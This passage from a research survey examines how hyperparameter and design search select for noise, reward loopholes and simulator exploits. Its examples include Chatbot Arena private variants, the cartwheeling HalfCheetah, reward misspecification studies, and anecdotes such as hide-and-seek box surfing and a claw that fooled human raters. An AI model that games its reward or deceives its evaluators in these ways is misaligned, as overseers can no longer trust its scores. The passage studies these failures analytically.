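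Two follow-up checks support the main result. The first, for one network on MNIST-1D, raised the number of configurations to 100 and used larger data sets. The share of ties was 53%, close to the earlier 57%. The second took the configurations chosen on CIFAR-10 and scored them on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The two kinds of tuning gave results within run-to-run noise of each other, as expected if the earlier gain had been luck.

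The experiment is less informative about people who tune persistently. Thirty configurations is a small number, and random search ignores earlier scores, so it can't build on lucky results as the majority-vote attack does. Fregonara and colleagues note that manual tuning or Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to choose what to try next, could overfit more. They cite a 2021 study by Makarova and colleagues in which Bayesian optimisation substantially overfitted a validation set. Each run also covers a single search, not years of work by many groups on the same data.

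### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. New questions arrive every day, so there is no fixed test set for developers to overfit through repeated use.

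Companies could still select on noise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some providers tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

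To test how much chance alone could change a model's score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. They do overlap. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models with errors of that size would differ by 12 points on average. But the overlap doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider who is allowed to publish the better of two such scores gains about 6 points on average without improving the model.

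The two sides disagree more about how much testing many versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated testing several versions and keeping the best, but gave inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that such results depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar gain. With 3,000 votes per model against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average.

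So the part of the gain that comes from luck is probably modest, and fresh votes remove it. Arena's rules now rely on those votes. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, providers may test several private versions, and a model tested this way has a preliminary score until it has collected enough votes after its release. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score permanently, but Arena still reports those scores only to the provider.

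Fresh votes don't help if a company has tuned its model to please Arena's voters. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta had customised the leaderboard's version of Llama 4 Maverick for human preference and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). New voters would presumably have liked that version for the same reasons as earlier ones. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model, which would be right if voters' taste were exactly what mattered. Willison, a blogger, objects that publishing only the winner encourages companies to game the system and hides how their other attempts did.

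Singh and colleagues tested how much a model can gain by learning what the leaderboard rewards. They trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but selection on a benchmark's peculiarities would still produce this pattern of a large gain on one test and little elsewhere.

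Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a company has tried. So in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead was no longer statistically convincing. The answer depends on how strongly the versions' scores are correlated. Under their assumptions, 27 related versions need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

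Yang and Chen's measurements complicate the argument that similarity between models leaves less room for luck. They compared versions of one small language model on a general-knowledge exam with about 14,000 questions and a set of about 1,300 school mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the correlation between versions was 0.90. But the leaderboard they studied gives each test equal weight in its average, and small tests have noisier scores. The mathematics problems accounted for 91% of the noise in the average of the two tests, and the versions agreed much less on those problems. The correlation between the average scores was only 0.46, which left more room for luck than the overall agreement suggests. That correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the exam's subjects, not its individual questions, as the random sample.

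They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed tests instead of votes. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be convincing even if its developers had tried only one version. Hidden selection matters for the other three leads. The model in third place, for example, had a convincing lead only if its developers had tried fewer than three versions. The method doesn't cover developers who use benchmark scores to design their next version.

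*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that any leaderboard that relies on the Bradley-Terry model can be manipulated, even if its operators run it in good faith.

### From photographs to simulators

A classifier can't change its test images, so exploiting a labelling error or telltale artefact that affects one image in a thousand adds at most 0.1 percentage points to its score. But a policy's actions determine what it encounters next. A flaw in the simulated ground that affects one step in a thousand of an ordinary walk can affect a whole episode if the policy learns to stay there. The reward from the exploit also has no upper limit comparable to 100% accuracy.

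This weakens the protection from similarity. Suppose a search produces 99 nearly identical gaits and one that skids. Their high average similarity limits the luck in the scores, but the search will still choose the skidding gait if it scores best. Yang and Chen similarly base their correction on the lowest correlation in a family rather than the average, because one unusual member among near-copies adds another chance at a high score even when the average correlation is high.

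The reassuring results about selection on noise probably also apply where researchers test policies on a fixed list of levels or recorded journeys and tune them by modest random search. They apply less well to a researcher who watches each result and builds on whatever worked, and they provide no estimate of how often tuning selects for flaws. The ImageNet replication comes closest to such an estimate, because the model rankings held even though its images differed systematically from the originals. A decade of competition had therefore not filled the top ranks with models that depended on peculiarities of the original test set.

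A similar test could be run on simulators by scoring old policies in a rebuilt version. Walker2D would suit this test because version 5 corrected the uneven friction of the feet. If all the old walkers' scores fell by about the same amount, the change in physics would be enough to explain the drop. If the most heavily tuned walkers' scores fell much more than those of untuned walkers trained in the same old version, that would suggest tuning had favoured policies that exploited the uneven friction.

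## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary the design

Several groups have trained policies under many designs and compared the results. The cartwheeling cheetah is the main case in which tuning favoured an odd use of the simulated physics. In most other experiments, the designs that looked best exploited a flaw in the reward, suited one learning algorithm or had lucky random seeds.

### The cartwheeling cheetah

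Zhang and colleagues tuned an algorithm called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) on HalfCheetah, a flat simulated body with one front leg and one back leg. The reward is essentially the body's forward speed. PETS learns to predict how the body will move and then plans with those predictions.

1. In the first episode the agent moves at random, and the program records what happens.
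2. Several neural networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each gives a range of likely outcomes instead of a single one.
3. At every step, a planner draws about 500 candidate sequences of actions, each 30 steps long, and uses the networks to predict how much reward each would earn.
4. The planner keeps the best tenth, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this about five times. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan and then plans again.
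5. After the episode, the networks train on all the recordings so far.

Each agent ran for 300 episodes of 1,000 steps. The numbers in the list are hyperparameters that a human expert had set and the outer loop could change. Zhang and colleagues divided them into three that control how the networks learn, such as the learning rate, and five that control the planner, such as its horizon. They usually tuned one group and left the other at the expert's values. The search scored each agent by its average return over its three most recent episodes.

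They compared four search methods, with a budget of about 12,000 episodes per search, or 40 full training runs.

- Random search drew 40 configurations independently and trained each one to the end.
- Hyperband started with more configurations but trained most of them only briefly. It kept the best third after 33 episodes and the best third of those after 100.
- Population-based training ran 40 agents side by side. Every five episodes it replaced the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, then altered the copies' hyperparameters.
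- Population-based training with backtracking also stored the best agents from all earlier stages. From time to time it replaced weak agents with stored ones.

The tuned agents earned 1.5 to 2 times the return of agents with the expert's settings on Hopper, a one-legged jumper, and about ten times as much on HalfCheetah. When population-based training tuned the network settings, the top five agents averaged a return of around 50,000. The standard task awards points at each step for speed in metres per second, so 50,000 points over 1,000 steps means an average of 50 metres a second, or 180 kilometres an hour. Agents that learned to run well scored around 10,000, or 10 metres a second.

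The faster agents were cartwheeling. Lambert and colleagues explain that an agent that stumbles and flips over can turn the fall into a cartwheel, and that repeated cartwheels build up far more speed than running.

### Copying and backtracking

Population-based training can spread a gait quickly once one agent has found it. Suppose one of the 40 agents learns to cartwheel, and in each round the eight agents due for replacement each copy a random member of the top eight. Each cartwheeler is then copied once per round on average, so their number doubles each round and reaches eight after three. From then on every copy is a cartwheeler, and after four more rounds the whole population cartwheels. The seven rounds take 35 of the 300 episodes. The real spread was less complete, at least when the search tuned the planner, where Zhang and colleagues attribute the high average to a few agents.

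Each copy of an agent received the original's networks, hyperparameters and recordings. The recordings matter because PETS can plan a cartwheel only if its networks predict one correctly, and the networks keep training on whatever data the agent has. When Zhang and colleagues copied everything except the recordings, the average performance of the top five agents fell by 25% in the planner search and by 75% in the network search.

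Backtracking had the opposite effect on the gait. A cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and falling lowers its reward. Backtracking replaced agents that had started to fall with stored agents that ran well, so in the planner search the whole population learned to run fast and scored around 10,000. Zhang and colleagues describe backtracking as the greedier method, since it selects on score more often. Here it found fewer exploits, because agents had to score poorly for a while before they could learn the exploit.

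This protection was probably accidental and did not hold everywhere. Zhang and colleagues' graph of the network search compares all four methods and has four "Simulation Broken" labels, which suggests that agents also found the gait under backtracking and random search. If random search did find it, 40 independent draws were enough, without copying or any other use of earlier scores.

A single setting may decide whether an agent can find the faster gaits. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 40 agents that differed only in their planning horizon. Agents with short horizons did well for the first ten episodes but never learned the gaits with higher returns. A researcher who judged designs after ten episodes would have tended to pick short horizons and might never have seen an agent cartwheel.

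### New runs with the winning settings

Zhang and colleagues then used the best settings from each search to train new agents on five seeds. Random search and Hyperband produce one fixed value per hyperparameter, but population-based training produces a schedule, in which the values change during training. The schedules did not transfer between runs. On HalfCheetah, agents trained with the schedules did worse than agents trained with the fixed settings, although population-based training had produced the best scores during the search.

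A schedule contains many more choices than a fixed setting, and each choice may fit an accident of the run it came from. The agents in the original search also received networks and recordings from one another, but a new agent following the schedule did not. So for someone who wants to publish hyperparameters, much of the schedule's advantage was luck.

But some of the new HalfCheetah runs broke the simulator again. The settings that had led to extreme speeds in the search did so on other seeds too, as expected if the search had selected settings that exploit a flaw in the simulator. Cartwheeling probably accounts for much of the tenfold gain over the expert, since even a return of 10,000 from running is only a fifth of the highest scores.

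### The cartwheel and the overflow

The cartwheel is unintended but consistent with the simulated physics. The reward increases with forward speed, whether or not the cheetah runs. A designer who cared about running could close this gap in the reward, for example by penalising a body that turns upside down.

Whether the cartwheel also counts as a simulator exploit depends on the goal. The simulated cheetah is flat, so it can't topple sideways, and its joints don't break. A real machine rolling at 180 kilometres an hour would probably destroy itself, so the gait would be an exploit for anyone building a running robot. Nobody was building one, so the question remains somewhat open.

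The overflow is a bug that occurred when the cheetah went so fast that a number in the simulation became too large for the program to handle, and MuJoCo warned that the simulation was unstable. In Lambert and colleagues' example, this happened 40 seconds into a 50-second episode. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues attribute the overflow to the speed of the cartwheels, but in a caption they describe a bug that allows the speed to grow to infinity. If a bug did inflate the speed before the crash, some of the highest returns came from numerical error as well as from rolling, and the two can't be separated using the scores alone.

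Lambert and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms have more potential than people thought, because better settings alone raised the score so much. They also conclude that MuJoCo's tasks have reached their limit and that using them as a benchmark left the field open to gaming. The first conclusion is right if HalfCheetah itself is the goal, but only the second seems useful to someone who uses HalfCheetah as a stand-in for real machines.

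The experiment is good evidence that tuning can select for a behaviour like this. With the expert's settings, agents earned about a tenth as much, so the cartwheel must have been rare or absent, and it turned up among the winners of several searches. But Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that automatic tuning raises scores, not to count exploits, and they didn't classify the agents by gait. Their searches on HalfCheetah all had about the same budget, except for one set that doubled it and also enlarged the search space, so the results can't show whether a longer search produces more cartwheels.

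Zhang and colleagues give no direct count of the agents that hit the overflow, but they stopped drawing a curve on their graphs once a third of the agents had hit it, which would be about 13 of 40. In population-based training, many of those 13 would be copies of the same few agents, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a fresh training run discovers the gait.

### Larger networks and flawed rewards

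In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) worked more systematically, deliberately building flaws into the rewards. Their four simulated tasks were controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions for a city, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward, which measured what they wanted, and one or more flawed proxy rewards, nine in all. Some proxies gave a goal too little weight, some replaced it with a similar-sounding measure and some measured it in only part of the simulated world. They trained each policy on a proxy, then scored it on that proxy and the true reward.

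They then made the networks larger, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The proxy reward generally rose. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those five it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

One of these cases concerns cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Policies with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the motorway then never had to brake, which raised the average speed, but the stopped cars made the average commute longer.

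The change in the insulin task was less dramatic. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy measured, but they used more insulin to do it. The true reward was based on cost, and Pan and colleagues found that the treatment cost more overall, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger network's policy, so whether that policy is worse depends on accepting cost as the goal.

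Researchers adjust network size, training time and the precision of actions in the outer loop. Selection can make the problem worse only if the harmful choice also raises the proxy score, since that is what the researcher sees. This was true of network size, and of training time in Riverraid, where both rewards rose at first and then the true one fell while the proxy kept rising. But when Pan and colleagues allowed finer control of the cars' acceleration, the proxy stayed roughly level and the true reward fell. More accurate information about infections in the COVID task had a similar, weaker effect. Selecting designs by proxy score would not have favored either change, so the harm in those cases came from training alone.

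The Riverraid reward that led to worse play after long training did not make play worse when the network grew. It would therefore be risky to test a reward by varying one design choice and assume that the others are safe.

A simple check on early results would not always have revealed the problem in advance either. Pan and colleagues ran 30 episodes with each of several policies and measured the correlation between the two rewards across episodes. It was positive in most tasks, including some where training ended badly. A researcher who confirmed on a small network that higher speed goes with shorter commutes could reasonably have trusted the speed measure and then scaled up past the point where it failed.

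To test warning systems later, one member of the team labelled policies of different sizes as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, leaving out unclear cases. Across five of the flawed rewards, 38 of the 74 labelled policies were problematic. This rate covers all the labelled policies, not just those with the highest proxy scores, but the same data could show whether the top scorers were problematic more often than the rest.

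In nearly all of these cases, a perfect simulator would give the same result, because the mistake is in the reward. One real simulator exploit did turn up by accident, in the game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues, so they collected the reward for surviving without flying anywhere. Pan and colleagues mention the bug only in passing and give no count, so it is unclear whether larger networks found it more often.

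### Reward functions that suit one learner

Researchers who tune a reward function by trial and error may also fit it to the learning algorithm they are using. Booth and colleagues tested this on the grid world where an agent looks for food and water. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions. The agents learned by Q-learning, a simple method that stores an estimate of how good each action is in each state.

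They ranked the reward functions by true score, changed one hyperparameter and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They first changed the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Even a tau of 0.12 means the rankings agree on only about 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Tau between the rankings under two different learning rates was 0.11.

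The discount factor matters here, probably because it changes how much a distant reward is worth to the agent. In the larger version of the grid, food and water can be 16 steps apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 16 steps away is worth 85% of an immediate one, but with 0.8 it is worth less than 3%. A reward function that works with the higher discount factor may give an agent with the lower one no reason to cross the grid.

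Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since ten training runs give only a rough average. Booth and colleagues therefore reran the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward function gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and took away a point otherwise. With this function, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger and agents with 0.99 spent only about 13,000, a difference much too large to be luck.

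Another rerun happens to show selection on noise. Among 107 reward functions tested with more complex algorithms, one had scored about 232,000 with the algorithm DDQN and about 100 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still significant but had shrunk by almost half, as expected when researchers pick a case because it is extreme.

The study with 30 human experts shows the same thing on a small scale. Of the 22 participants assessed, 15 had abandoned a reward function that did clearly better with some standard algorithm. One dropped a reward function that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000. This kind of overfitting distorts comparisons between algorithms. It does much less harm to someone who only wants a good policy from the algorithm they already use, because the finished policy may be fine.

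Sixteen of the 30 experts (53%) also submitted reward functions that were wrong for at least one placement of food and water. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. One expert gave the agent 0.3 points for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues trace many such errors to a habit of scoring each state by how good it seems, without adding up the reward an agent could collect over a whole episode. These too are loopholes in the reward rather than the simulator, and a better learning algorithm would be more likely to find them.

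Trial and error also removes some exploits. In the survey of 24 practitioners, seven said they had seen an agent exploit a loophole in their latest reward function and had changed the function to close it.

### Tuning the reward and the hyperparameters together

If the best reward depends on the hyperparameters, it makes sense to search over both at once. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, write the outer loop as a single problem, which is to choose θ, α and w to maximise

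O(A_θ(M_{α,w})).

Here M_{α,w} is the simulator with a reward that has weights w and overall scale α. The learning algorithm A_θ has hyperparameters θ and returns a policy, and O measures how well that policy does the task. O is separate from the reward the agent trains on, so a researcher can compare designs that have different rewards. For a simulated humanoid, O is the distance walked, and for a robot arm that cleans a table, O is the amount of dirt wiped off.

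Dierkes and colleagues searched with DEHB, which combines an evolutionary method with Hyperband's shortened training runs. With the SAC algorithm and a budget of 80 full training runs, tuning the reward and hyperparameters together raised the humanoid's median score from 3,273 with default settings to 6,033. Tuning only the hyperparameters gave 4,881, and tuning only the reward gave 5,284. On the table-wiping task, tuning both raised the score from 101 to 136 out of a possible 142, though tuning only the hyperparameters gave 132. The team retrained every winner on ten new seeds before scoring it, so these gains are not the result of lucky tuning seeds.

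A separate task measure should help against loopholes in the training reward. If some reward weights lead the humanoid to collect points while standing still, the distance walked will be low and the search will drop those weights. The measure can't help against flaws in the simulated physics, because a gait that slides on faulty ground would also cover more distance. Dierkes and colleagues watched the policies and reported better behaviour in several tasks, but they were not looking for exploits and give no count of them.

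They also tried subtracting one standard deviation from the average score, to favour policies that perform consistently. On the humanoid task with SAC, this cut the variation between episodes from 12% of the score to 1% and left the score about the same. A penalty like this would favour an exploit that works every time over one that works only occasionally.

### Settings that suit the tuning seeds

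Eimer and colleagues measured how much worse tuned configurations score on new seeds. They tuned learning algorithms on two simple tasks, Acrobot and Pendulum, judging each configuration on one to ten seeds, and then tested the best configurations on ten new seeds. In the table, the first number in each pair is the score on the tuning seeds and the second is the score on the new seeds. Lower scores are better.

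| Tuning seeds | Acrobot, random search | Pendulum, random search | Acrobot, DEHB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 → 137 | 89 → 168 | 71 → 341 |
| 3 | 88 → 99 | 151 → 159 | 76 → 381 |
| 5 | 89 → 117 | 135 → 398 | 79 → 465 |
| 10 | 108 → 100 | 145 → 150 | 156 → 465 |

Random search behaves roughly as the theory predicts. With one tuning seed, the score nearly doubles on new seeds, and with ten it hardly changes. The result for five seeds on Pendulum doesn't fit this pattern, but its standard deviation was larger than its average, so a few very bad runs probably explain it.

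With DEHB on Acrobot, the score on new seeds got worse as the number of tuning seeds rose from one to five, when it should have improved. An Acrobot policy that never succeeds scores 500, so an average of 465 after tuning on five seeds means that at most about one new run in twelve can have gone well. Settings that unreliable would do well on five tuning seeds in a row only about four times in a million, so luck with seeds can't be the whole explanation. Something else must have differed between the tuning runs and the test runs, perhaps DEHB's shortened training. Luck could explain the single-seed score, since a setting that works a third of the time can easily succeed once.

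Eimer and colleagues also varied the search budget, which few studies do. On three robot tasks and three video games, they gave each search method first 16 and then 64 training runs. DEHB made good use of the larger budget, but random search did not. On the robot tasks, random search overfitted the tuning seeds, and its average rank among the methods worsened from 2.3 to 3.3. More search therefore increased selection on noise for random search but not for DEHB. The robot tasks included a version of HalfCheetah, but the study scored results by return and did not classify the winners by how they moved.

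Noisy selection can also lead to wrong conclusions about which algorithm is best. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* trained four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times for every hyperparameter setting, to establish their correct ranking on each task. It then drew small samples from these runs to imitate 10,000 papers, each of which tuned every algorithm on a few runs and reported a ranking. The table shows how often the ranking was wrong.

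| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Many papers use ten runs or fewer. The benchmark addresses this by choosing one setting per algorithm for all six tasks together, based on average performance, and then running that setting many more times. With only three runs per setting in the selection stage, the overall order was right in all 10,000 imitation papers. However, some algorithms do badly when one setting has to serve every task. One did worse than random behaviour on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, although it had looked reliable when the researchers tuned it for each task.

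The loss from sharing a setting was larger for the two algorithms with 72 settings to choose from than for the two with 48. The researchers say this is unsurprising, because a longer list offers more chances to fit a particular task. The difference is weak evidence about the effect of k, since the two pairs of algorithms also differ in other ways. It also isn't evidence about exploits, because a learning rate that suits Cliff World and fails on Lunar Lander may still be a good choice for Cliff World.

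The way the benchmark combines scores might limit exploits as a side effect. It replaces each return with the fraction of other runs on the same task that scored lower. A cheetah that cartwheels to 50,000 points therefore gets at most a slightly better score than one that runs to 10,000, and the settings that produced it would also have to do well on the other tasks.

### Counting exploits among the winners

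A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up no experiment that varies the number of designs tried and counts the exploits among the winners. A longer search might find one. The closest match was the position paper by Vandergrift and colleagues, who reason about how tuning works but don't count exploits.

Such a count would not always require new training. Random search trains every configuration independently, so a researcher with the finished runs can draw small groups from them and see which configuration a shorter search would have picked, much as the cross-environment benchmark imitated 10,000 papers. The researcher would only need to watch the policies and label the exploits. Suppose four of 40 random configurations produce a cheetah that cartwheels, and those four have the highest scores. A search would then pick a cartwheel 10% of the time if it tried one configuration,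 43% if it tried five, and 70% if it tried ten.

The method doesn't work for population-based training or for a person who adjusts the design after each result, because later designs depend on earlier ones. Studying those cases would require repeating the whole search many times at each budget, and each search as large as the ones on HalfCheetah takes 40 full training runs.

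## Collected exploit cases and comparisons with the physical world

Nobody seems to have counted exploits among the winners of a search, so most of what researchers know about simulator exploits comes from anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes, selected from 90 submissions, about programs that evolve solutions by copying, mutating and selecting candidates. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) adds 26 from across machine learning. Many of the anecdotes are not about simulator exploits but about things like badly written rewards or brilliant moves in Go. In the newer collection, six concern agents that exploited a weakness in their environment, and two of those six happened outside any simulation. A few other studies measure the flaw term directly by running the same policies in a simulator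 and on a robot.

### Exploit, patch, new exploit

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are probably the best-known case. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a MuJoCo world of walls, boxes and ramps, where agents can grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders gain a point if all of them are hidden from the seekers and lose a point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite score. The seekers can't move during the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

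According to Dharna and colleagues, an early version of the hide-and-seek game had an endless floor, and the hiders always won by picking up a wall and running away backwards behind it. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a ten-point penalty for going too far outside it. The hiders then found that they could push a ramp through the wall by moving it into a corner at just the right angle, so the seekers could no longer use it.

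The seekers also found an exploit. After more than 100 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking the ramps at the edge of the play area so that no seeker could climb in. The researchers expected play to stop developing at that point, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. Agents in the simulator can push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and an agent holding the box beneath it moves the box too, whereas a real seeker would have nothing to push against. The researchers kept this exploit in the published version, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before they built their shelter.

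All of this happened within single training runs, so it isn't evidence that tuning selects for exploits. But the design did affect how far play developed. Runs never converged when the batch size (the amount of experience behind each update) was a quarter of the default or less, and runs in a less varied world went through fewer stages. A team that tuned its design for the most sophisticated play would probably have ended up with agents that surf on boxes.

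Another case, retold by Lehman and colleagues, is closer to a search over designs. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied virtual robots in a simulator that, to save computing time, took larger time steps when a body had fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells. In the long gap between steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a force that required no energy from the robot, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum body size, changed the time-step calculation and added damping on contact with the ground. Someone who tried forty body sizes by hand and kept the fastest could have ended up with the same robots, because the simulator's error depended on body size.

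After researchers patch one exploit, the search may find another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and scored each one with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The first result put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next search found an arrangement that broke another law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

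Patching is even harder when the simulator is a neural network, because there is no single line of code to correct. In a 2018 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the shooting game VizDoom, then trained a small controller to dodge fireballs inside that imitation. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing and made fireballs vanish as they formed. The researchers warned that such a policy would usually fail in the real game, which doesn't work that way.

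### What people notice when they watch

In nearly all of these stories, someone noticed the exploit and responded, so human tuning can work against exploits as well as for them. But researchers often can't detect an exploit from the score alone. In simulated battles from the game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which grow back. The agents let the shields recover and shot at them again instead of winning. After the researchers fixed this, the agents learned to run out of the zone in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. The rewards rose as if the agents were learning to fight, and Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the team noticed the problem only when it looked at the behaviour.

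Peter Krcah had a similar surprise with virtual creatures that were supposed to jump. Krcah first scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by the height their lowest block reached, and some results improved nearly tenfold. Video showed that the record-breakers were heavy heads on long thin poles, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. These creatures exploited loopholes in the score rather than the physics, but a physics bug would have been just as easy to miss in a table of results.

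Inspection can reveal an exploit when the behaviour looks absurd, as it did here. A score that is too good to believe can also reveal one. Robert Feldt evolved brake controls for aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect results suspiciously early. Forces too large for the program to store had rolled over to zero, so the program scored the most violent stops as the gentlest.

Other problems are hard to see. A simulated claw that learned from human ratings placed itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object, until the researchers added visual cues for depth. Some behaviour looks wrong only to an expert. One agent kept the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, and the reactor's physicists objected that this strained the machine.

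An environment may also seem free of exploits until a better method finds one. In a task from the dungeon game NetHack, the agent has to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. A new method succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier ones. Its agents stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters, sometimes the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick, so inspecting their agents would not have revealed it.

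Exploits that give a small advantage are probably the hardest to catch, since a gait that gains 3% from a slippery foot looks much like any other gait. Suppose a project produces ten exploits, eight absurd and two subtle, and the researchers catch 90% of the absurd ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average 2.6 exploits remain, of which 1.8 are subtle, so the share of subtle ones has risen from 20% to 69%.

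People also have limited time to watch agents. Baker and colleagues expected that judging agents by eye would become intractable as environments grew. Dharna and colleagues write that manual inspection can't keep up with the number and variety of exploits that more capable models may find.

### What the collections leave out

The anecdotes are good evidence of how exploits work but poor evidence of how common they are, because they rarely include how many designs the researchers tried or how many agents behaved normally. Most of the exploits arose from training or evolution within one run, under a design the researchers had already chosen.

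The selection of stories is also far from random. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection, and explain that most cases are never published because researchers usually treat such behaviour as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on. The HalfCheetah cartwheel joined a list of examples that DeepMind keeps after a thread about it went viral, according to Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. Subtle exploits are almost certainly underrepresented, since no collection can include the ones nobody noticed.

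Similar tricks turn up under very different methods. An evolutionary search produced a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows with its feet in the air, and a reinforcement learning method later produced a humanoid that moved on its hips. Dharna and colleagues take this as a sign that such behaviour doesn't depend on the algorithm. If they are right, the choice of algorithm would do little either to avoid exploits or to select for them. But the two cases are weak evidence, because both methods were designed to collect as many different gaits as possible.

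### Sliding along walls in Habitat

Comparisons with physical robots can reveal exploits that look normal on screen. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better scores in Habitat mean better performance on a robot. Habitat is a simulator in which agents move through 3D scans of buildings. The agent receives the distance and direction of a goal, moves in 25-centimetre steps, and must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal.

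The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three different ways, scanned each arrangement and loaded it into the Habitat simulator. They had trained nine policies that differed in their sensors and simulator settings. Each policy drove a small wheeled robot along five routes per arrangement, three times each, and then did the same in simulation, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and 405 in Habitat. The robot runs took about 40 hours and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

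They scored the policies by success rate and by a path-weighted score, which is highest only when a run succeeds along the shortest route. They first used nearly the same settings as the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, and then looked for settings that better predicted the robot's results.

| Comparison of simulator and robot | Challenge settings | Changed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
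| Correlation of path-weighted scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

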